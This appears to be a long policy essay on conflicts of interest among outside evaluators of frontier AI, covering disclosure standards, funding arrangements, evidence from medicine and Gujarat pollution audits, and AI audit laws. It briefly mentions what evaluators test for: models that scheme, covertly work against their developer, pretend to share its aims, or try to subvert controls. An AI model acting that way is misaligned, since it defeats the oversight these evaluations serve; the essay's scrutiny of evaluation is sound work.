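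Donors' holdings are harder to trace because the money passes through intermediaries. METR's list of supporters includes recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly directs Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Gyges traces another chain from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR grew out of. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof. An evaluator is less likely to think about a donor's investments while reading a transcript if the donor is more distant, so a long funding chain should be disclosed on the form but given little weight.

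### Interests that reward alarm

Some evaluators sell a remedy for the problem they look for. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, and its website advertises a monitoring tool called Watcher. The advertisement runs across the top of Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), an essay on how outsiders should assess scheming. Apollo may well have built the tool because its researchers believe the danger is real, but a buyer is more likely to want monitoring software after reading that models scheme.

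Nonprofit evaluators use their findings to raise money. METR's fundraising page mentions its best-known result, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. It also cites the first *Frontier Risk Report*. An organisation that found nothing to worry about for several years would have a harder time making such an appeal, though donors may also reward a reputation for accuracy.

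Evaluators can also have prior convictions that don't depend on money. METR says in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests, and that the world needs early warnings. People who believe this may look harder for danger, which is useful in a red-teamer, but they may also read an ambiguous transcript as a sign of danger. Critics have convictions too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which attacks evaluators' independence, refers in passing to "crank claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity".

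Much of the public argument about evaluators' beliefs concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money. Its donors paid for a good deal of the early work on AI catastrophe. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing safety groups as too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for ties to the movement and to the companies. A lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

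A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. Companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do. The timing is relevant, but a reader would also want to know when talks about the board seat began. Expertise is a good reason to hire people from the laboratories, but it doesn't justify omitting their ties from the report.

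Bak-Coleman makes a broader charge, listing staff and money that have moved between AI companies, charities and evaluators. For instance, the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight previously worked at OpenAI, at a university centre funded by effective altruists, and at a philanthropy in the same movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were funded by oil investors. He anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, and replies that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions.

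That reply seems hasty, because someone who has sold their shares has lost one of the strongest reasons to protect the company, and a reader should treat them differently from someone who hasn't. A map of who has worked where also can't show the direction of any bias in findings. One complaint about effective altruism is that evaluators exaggerate the danger because the movement fears catastrophe, and another is that they go easy on Anthropic because their friends and funders are there. Both could be true, since an evaluator might overstate the risk from AI in general and still be kinder to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Comparing its reports on different developers could reveal the favouritism, but detecting a general tendency to overstate risk would require a comparison with evaluators who hold other convictions.

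### AEF-1 and METR's conflict policy

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. This standard for outside testing is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum.

Three of its requirements concern conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 bars the company under test from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. One of the more specific questions that follow is whether anyone on the evaluation team "simultaneously" has a job with the company under test or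 a direct competitor. Others cover equity, including stakes that a competitor holds in the evaluator.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, goes further for evaluators who work inside a developer. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no reward should depend on the findings. The ban on other business would be hard to meet in practice. Anthropic names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, and in December 2025 the two companies had announced a commercial partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture also helps clients adopt Claude, which gives it an obvious reason not to embarrass Anthropic.

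METR's policy, as quoted by Bak-Coleman, has staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and of how the person who has it contributed to the assessment. Staff then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published all of this. METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports.

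Unlike a checklist, this test catches ties that nobody thought to list. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the stranger's reaction. They know the colleague and probably think well of them, much as the medical residents Dana describes trusted their own judgment more than other physicians'. Showing the written details to an actual stranger would be an easy improvement.

### Gaps in the standard

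People involved with the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, and he responded to it on 3 December. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields, and compares its questions with the rules of medical and scientific journals.

The question about staff who "simultaneously" work for a developer is his easiest target. An evaluator could have left the company last month, finished a consulting contract last week or have a job offer in hand, and still truthfully answer "no". The scientific journal PNAS counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

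- One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while working on an assessment of the company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the safety document for its model GPT-4o. He later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
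- Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI does not appear in the AEF-1 checklist of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*.

In the first case, METR evidently told readers about the job talks although the question didn't require it, since Bak-Coleman's evidence for them is a link to the disclosures section of METR's own report. Section 2.4 also includes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which should cover a job offer. But people filling in a long form tend to answer only the specific questions, and replacing "simultaneously" with "in the past four years, or in prospect" would easily fix this one.

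Rivals' stakes are harder to address. Section 2.2 forbids control by the company under test but not by its competitors, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require disclosure but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that no public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

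The direction of any bias isn't obvious, since a harsh report on OpenAI might please an investor and a mild one might keep a valuable client. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology handle comparable conflicts on their guideline panels by letting a member with ties to a maker of a competing drug discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them. Evaluators could similarly let a person with such ties run tests while others draw the conclusions. This rule works less well when the whole organisation has the tie, as at Goodfire.

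Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, that its family rules are too narrow, and that it can't deal with the hope of future access. He is right about donors, and a reasonable threshold would keep the burden small. For example, an evaluator could ask anyone who supplies more than 5% of its income whether they hold a large stake in a developer. Which relatives to include is a judgment call. The questions on equity cover a spouse or a dependant but would miss shares given to a sister. Nearly every evaluator of unreleased models wants future access, so disclosing that hope does little to help readers distinguish between evaluators. Only a change in the terms of access would reduce the pressure.

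### A sample form

Transluce publishes enough about itself to fill in most of a disclosure form. The form here is for a test of an OpenAI model and draws mainly on Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026. Brackets mark what Transluce would have to add for a particular test.

| Interest | Entry for Transluce | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | None; no paid evaluations so far | None |
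| Donations from OpenAI employees | 6% of 2025 revenue, unrestricted | Slightly milder |
| Donations from Anthropic employees | 32% of 2025 revenue, unrestricted | Harsher on OpenAI, if anything |
| Free computing | Allowed, with disclosure where used [market value] | Milder |
| Future access | [Further tests planned or hoped for] | Milder |
| Equity | Transluce holds none; it recuses anyone with a significant interest, including through a spouse or dependant | Little |
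| Past and prospective jobs | It recuses current OpenAI workers; the policy has no look-back period and no specific rule on job offers [past work and any talks] | Usually milder |
| Family and social ties | Staff must report potential conflicts [ties at OpenAI] | Milder |
| Donors' holdings | [Large donors' stakes in AI companies] | Depends on the company |
| Products | Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents | Harsher |
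| Public positions | Works for independent oversight of AI; chairs the AI Evaluator Forum | Perhaps harsher |

I would first discuss the 32% of Transluce's income that comes from Anthropic's employees, who gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's did. These are personal gifts, which their employer can't simply cancel, and people who donate to an evaluator of AI may want it to be strict with everyone. I would be more worried about a test of an Anthropic model, where unwelcome findings could upset donors with a direct stake.

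Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they donated. Someone who resigned in May and donated in June would not appear in either percentage, even if they still held millions of dollars in shares. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing donations made by frontier AI company employees or at their direction.

### What disclosure does to advisers and readers

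Disclosure is supposed to let readers correct for bias. This works only if disclosure doesn't make the adviser more biased and readers discount the advice by about the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested both conditions by having participants guess the value of jars of coins after a brief look from a distance. Participants earned more for accurate guesses and received advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some of the advisers paid for high guesses knew that the guesser would learn of this conflict.

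Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers discounted the disclosed advice more, guessing about $6 below it, compared with $3 when the conflict was hidden. But the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses still rose from about $17 to $18, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure gave advisers a moral licence to exaggerate and a tactical reason to, since they expected guessers to discount their advice.

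This effect should be weaker among red-teamers. The advisers were strangers who gave a single number and had no reputation to lose, whereas other experts can check a red-teamer's published tests if the evaluator releases the transcripts. The result is more worrying for the parts of a report that nobody can check, such as an overall judgment that the risk is low.

Readers can also discount findings too crudely. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent American internists abstracts describing trials of invented drugs, varying the quality of the trial and the funding statement independently. The 269 who replied were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But their odds of expressing greater willingness were 0.52 times as high when a drug company funded the trial as when the US National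 Institutes of Health (NIH) did. If half the doctors would have been willing to prescribe a drug when the NIH funded the trial, about 34% would have been willing when a drug company did.

Doctors discounted industry-funded trials by about the same amount whether the trials were good or bad. They also rated the methods of these trials as less rigorous even when the methods were identical. Lima and colleagues warn reviewers against this mistake. A reader of AI evaluations could make the same mistake by dismissing a careful test because the developer paid for it.

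Reviewers who read a whole paper seem to react less to disclosed conflicts. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which some reviewers received the authors' conflict of interest disclosures with the manuscript and others did not. Across about 3,000 reviews, the average quality score was 2.74 out of 5 with disclosures and 2.70 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The scores barely differed even for papers whose authors had conflicts to declare.

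The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Doctors reading an abstract have little else to go on, so the funder stands out, while reviewers have pages of methods to judge and may see the disclosure as a formality. Most people will read about an AI evaluation in a paragraph of a system card or news story, which is closer to the doctors' situation. The developer should therefore include the disclosure in its summary rather than leave it at the back of the evaluator's full report.

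Under American disclosure laws, a public federal database called Open Payments has listed drug company payments to individual doctors since 2014. *Public Awareness of and Contact With Physicians Who Receive Industry Payments* (Pham-Kanter, Mello and colleagues, 2017) found that 65% of surveyed adults had recently seen a doctor who had received a payment, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor had. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) linked the database to lower trust in doctors, including those who had taken no money.

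Evidence on whether disclosure changes doctors' prescribing is mixed. *Effect of Physician Payment Disclosure Laws on Prescribing* (Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair, 2012) found little or no change after Maine and West Virginia introduced disclosure laws. *"Let the Sunshine In"* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) found that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions in all three drug classes examined. Guo and colleagues think doctors monitored themselves more closely once the payments were public. But Massachusetts also restricted gifts and meals, so disclosure may not account for the whole reduction.

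Disclosure may do more good when the person can still refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them, and more of them refused it when they would have to disclose it. This favours having evaluators fill in a disclosure form before they sign the contract. A form completed after the test can inform readers, but by then the evaluator has taken the money and can no longer refuse it.

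### FrontierMath

The harm of late disclosure became clear with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch had paid mathematicians to write original problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work only after this announcement, in a note added to its paper.

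In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's funding. The contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see.

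Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly did not know that OpenAI would have exclusive access. She said most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. Because the disclosure came late, they did not have the choice that Sah and Loewenstein gave their advisers.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's December test had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems, any of which could explain the gap between the scores. An earlier disclosure would have let outsiders ask for a hidden set of problems before the first score came out, instead of arguing afterwards about whether to believe it.

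## Choosing and paying the evaluator

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Even if Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding on the first day, OpenAI would still have been its customer. Removing the conflict requires changing who picks the evaluator or who pays.

Developers now usually choose their evaluators and often pay them. Credit rating is the standard warning against this arrangement. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that graded their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could try another, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues recount in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), provides better evidence.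 It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Who could pay instead

The table compares five arrangements. Random assignment is a way of picking the evaluator, so it can go with any source of money.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Speed | Access | New conflicts |
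|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires | High; it can pick people who know its systems | Fast | Whatever the developer allows | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Donors pay | High, but in small teams | Depends on staff and fundraising | Whatever the developer allows | Donors' convictions and holdings |
| A government tests | Good where it can match private salaries | Varies with staff and politics | By consent, unless a law compels it | Pressure from ministers who want AI investment, or want to look tough |
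| A levy or pooled fund pays | Whatever the fund can buy | Slow to set up | By consent, unless the same law compels it | Evaluators court the fund's administrator |
| A third party assigns at random | Average for the pool, with some poor matches | Needs a pool of cleared evaluators in advance | By consent, unless a law compels it | Few, apart from side payments |

Speed is less of an advantage when the developer also sets the deadline. Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints that developers have demanded extremely short turnarounds, which leave evaluators little time to find anything.

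Donors can free an evaluator from relying on a developer's fees, but they rarely match the developer's budget. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked for about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI. That averages about $200 million a year per company, 40 times what METR sought for each line of work.

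Governments have more money than donors but don't always spend it on evaluating AI. AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less. Kalkar and colleagues would consider keeping the body that licenses evaluators outside government, because public bodies face salary caps and changes of political direction. Those problems would affect a government's own testers at least as much.

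Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers, who have a reason to want accurate reports because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This incentive works best for ordinary harms, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. The insurer has little reason to pay for a careful estimate of a catastrophe that would cost a hundred times that limit.

#### A levy on developers

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a law should make developers pay in advance, on a sliding scale, into a common fund. One body would decide which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Neither the developers nor the evaluators would have a say in running the fund. Some of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. (All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation,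 so they have an interest in seeing such work funded.)

The precedents cited for having companies fund independent oversight are weaker than they look. American public companies pay mandatory fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the board only oversees auditors, and each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, but they still sponsor most of the trials under review, and the sponsorship effect arises in those trials. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the platform's content decisions, but the board can't continue indefinitely unless Meta adds money.

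The Health Effects Institute is a closer match. It studies the health effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other. But it is a research organisation, and carmakers do not need its approval to sell their cars.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternative ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. In September of that year, Anthropic acknowledged that there was still no settled system.

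### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the evaluator comes from factory audits. Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required plants with high pollution potential to have an annual environmental audit by an auditor they choose and pay. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

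Auditors, plants and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors must have skipped some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010. They introduced the first three of these changes in 2009 and the last in 2010:

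- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and they never audited plants of this type themselves, so they had no customers among them to protect.
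- Pay depended on accuracy. Auditors in the half whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

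The comparison showed that auditors under the old system were making up numbers. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the re-checks found levels above it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a wide one.

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
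|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings for all pollutants together were within the limits, but re-checks found 56%. The new system narrowed this gap from 29 percentage points to 6, a cut of roughly 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the second row of the table shows.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, as measured in a survey about six months after the last audits, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most. Duflo and colleagues think these plants expected the regulator to receive honest reports and act on them. That expectation was reasonable, because the regulator had disconnected the power or water of about 10% of the plants at least once in the year before the study.

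In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, auditing some plants assigned to them at random under the new system and others that had hired them. Reports were still more truthful under the new system when the researchers compared the same auditor's work across the two, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

#### Which part deserves the credit

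The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central pay and re-checks. Every plant in the new system got all three, so only the full package had a proper comparison group. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that paying for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year, but they did not randomise that part separately.

They also argue that each part depends on the others. If a central fund raises the fee but nobody re-checks the work, the auditor can take the higher fee and still accept a side payment from the plant. Re-checks are a weak deterrent if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency continue to win business. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements. This argument makes economic sense, but it is not an empirical result.

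The higher fee probably didn't work as a reward for honesty. The researchers estimated that taking all the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, but the fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who started taking measurements instead of making them up was therefore slightly worse off on average. The higher fee made honest work affordable, but something else in the package must have motivated auditors to do it.

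Some popular safeguards were not enough in Gujarat. The old system already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and threatened to strike off anyone who filed false reports. These rules applied to both groups of plants, yet auditors working under the old system still made up a great deal of what they reported. An AI policy that offers only certification and rotation would resemble Gujarat's old system.

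#### From factories to frontier models

Four differences limit what AI companies can borrow from Gujarat. The first is that a second laboratory can measure a pollutant's concentration ten days later, while two competent red-teamers may honestly find different flaws in the same model. Re-checks would still work for the repeatable parts of an evaluation, such as rerunning a reported jailbreak or rescoring a sample of transcripts, but they would work badly for an overall judgment that a model is unlikely to scheme.

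The second difference is legal. A plant that refused an audit risked closure, so it couldn't avoid an auditor it disliked, whereas a frontier developer that has volunteered for testing can withdraw. Random assignment would therefore need either a law or a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could do much the same job. A random draw among AI evaluators might send a specialist in deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses. Drawing only among specialists in the relevant risk would avoid this, but some fields have only two or three. A more practical option is to let the developer choose the main evaluator and have someone else pick the re-checker at random, because repeating a test takes less specialised knowledge than designing one.

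Another difference is that Gujarat's auditors invented readings, while there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. Re-checks of AI evaluations would mainly have to catch the unintentional bias that Moore and colleagues found in the auditors they studied. The threat of exposure might deter this bias less than it deters fabrication, because people who believe their own figures don't expect a re-check to contradict them.

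### Independence rules in medicine

Medicine has adopted many independence rules but tested few of them. In 2005 the journal JAMA began requiring an academic statistician to independently analyse company-funded trials that only the company's own statisticians had analysed. A second statistician can catch a wrong calculation or a convenient choice of method. But this happens after the trial, so it can't correct an unfair comparison. It also does nothing about trials that companies leave unpublished, which Oostrom thinks explain most of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drugs. Companies can also take their papers to another journal. Elizabeth Wager and colleagues found in 2010 that JAMA published fewer industry-funded trials after it introduced the rule. That drop may have made JAMA more reliable without improving the medical literature as a whole.

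Guideline panels, which tell doctors what to prescribe, have a different rule. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that members with conflicts should be a minority of any panel and that the chair should have none. The American heart associations similarly let some conflicted members speak but not vote. Conflicted experts can still persuade the other members under these limits, even though they can't outvote them. The case for such limits rests mostly on common sense, because panels that follow them tend to differ from other panels in many other ways, which makes the effect of the limits hard to isolate.

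The rule with the most evidence behind it limits a sponsor's control over a trial. In 2001 the editors of several leading medical journals announced that they would refuse studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Nejstgaard and colleagues tentatively found that a company's influence over a trial matters more than its money, which gives this approach some support. If that finding holds up, a developer that pays for a test but leaves the design, analysis and wording to the evaluator does much less harm than one that also edits the report.

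The evidence for the Gujarat package is stronger than the evidence for any of these medical rules, but nobody has tried the package on drug trials. A commissioner therefore has to choose between a well-tested arrangement from a distant field and lightly tested rules from a closer one.

### The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI chose

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators. Both companies chose the evaluators themselves.

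Anthropic looks for evaluators with expertise and independence. Expertise includes knowing how an evaluation can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Besides the ban on equity, independence means that the evaluator should not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally. The company has named METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

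Accenture fits the independence criterion worst. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations, although Anthropic said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluations, which separates them somewhat from the consultants who help clients adopt Claude. That separation would matter more if Faculty's managers had no stake in Accenture's wider relationship with Anthropic.

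The announcement came out on the same day as the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. Its more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, oppose other significant business between a developer and its embedded evaluators. They also ask developers to embed several evaluators with different views, and to set up funding that would survive an unflattering report. Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from such funding, but the request is still a good one, because a five-year grant that the developer can't cancel removes most of the worry about next year's fee.

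METR meets the test of financial independence more easily because it refuses the companies' money, but it relies on them for access and free tokens, which makes operational independence harder. Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company's protocols for them include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The assignments differ a good deal:

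- Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the means of controlling them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce is spending six weeks on site reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
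- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, because helping the developer debug its training is useful but improves the product Goodfire would have to judge. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may reflect good motives, but OpenAI could return with a better offer, so Goodfire should list a possible sale on its disclosure form, just as an employee should list job talks.

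Apollo has a milder version of the same problem. It worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to prevent scheming, and it will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion. An evaluator who has published a favourable view of a method may be slow to notice when it fails. But few outsiders understand these methods as well as Apollo does.

Mowshowitz complains that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive. Both companies chose METR, which usefully allows it to compare two developers from the inside, but if METR has a blind spot, both companies' evaluations may share it.

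### The January 2026 auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, gives the most detailed rules so far for choosing an auditor. It defines an auditor as an outsider who uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims. Many of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce.

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and disclose indirect interests, such as an index fund that holds the company. Other team members may own shares but must disclose them. Recent employees of the developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question if a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive. Brundage and colleagues admit that a lead auditor could serve as a front while a conflicted subcontractor does the real work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings,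 a practice that research on financial audits has linked to better results.

The proposal also discourages an auditor from depending on one client. Other professions often start to worry when a client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that earns all its fees from frontier AI developers needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. There are hardly that many such developers, and not all of them buy audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the threshold might have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other work.

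A cap on the share of an evaluator's revenue that can come from one client favours large consultancies. Accenture would probably pass easily despite its commercial ties to Anthropic, because it has so many other clients, while a small evaluator with three customers and no other business with them would fail. The cap measures how badly losing a client would hurt the whole firm, but not how badly it would hurt the manager in charge of the account, so a large firm should apply the same test to the unit that does the evaluation.

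### Audit laws

American lawmakers have started to write the independence of AI evaluators into law. Many of their bills use the term "independent verification organisation" for a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws and proposals as of October 2026.

Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Much depends on how regulators interpret "financially independent". If they read it as accountants do, a developer could still choose and pay its auditor, provided that the auditor held no shares and had no other improper ties. If they read it literally, an auditor that relies on developers'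 fees wouldn't qualify, and somebody would have to set up a fund to pay auditors.

California's SB 813, from September 2026, regulates evaluators but doesn't require developers to use them. Organisations can earn a designation from the state's Government Operations Agency by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The designation should help buyers recognise a serious evaluator, but developers can still choose the most lenient of the designated organisations.

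Connecticut will approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot, and a company that passes their checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This incentive may attract developers who would otherwise avoid testing, but it also makes a pass more valuable, which increases the pressure on evaluators to grant one.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors. The condition is understandable while there are so few, but a developer could avoid external evaluation by not looking very hard.

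No enacted American law has a third party choose the evaluator instead of the company, as the first step in Gujarat did. The two federal proposals in the list, a discussion draft from June and a bill from July, would have a government body license evaluators and would require checks every six months. Licensing resembles the certification that Gujarat already had.

### Would strict rules exclude the competent?

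The usual objection to strict independence rules is that hardly anyone would qualify as an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Many other experts hold shares in the companies. Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors, and cite a warning that shared social circles could produce a "monoculture" of similar ideas about risk.

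Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude evaluators such as METR. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. If that is right, applying those rules would remove one of the most experienced evaluators in the field, and a developer would happily replace it with a firm that has no social ties but doesn't know where to look for problems.

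The objection is a good one against rules about who may work on an evaluation, but it is much weaker against rules about who chooses and pays the evaluator. The Gujarat reform excluded nobody, and the same firms produced better reports under different incentives. A pooled fund could likewise pay METR, Apollo or a university group without requiring anyone to give up friendships. This would remove the conflict created by the developer's fee without losing any expertise, though other conflicts would remain, such as a tester's hope of a job at the developer.

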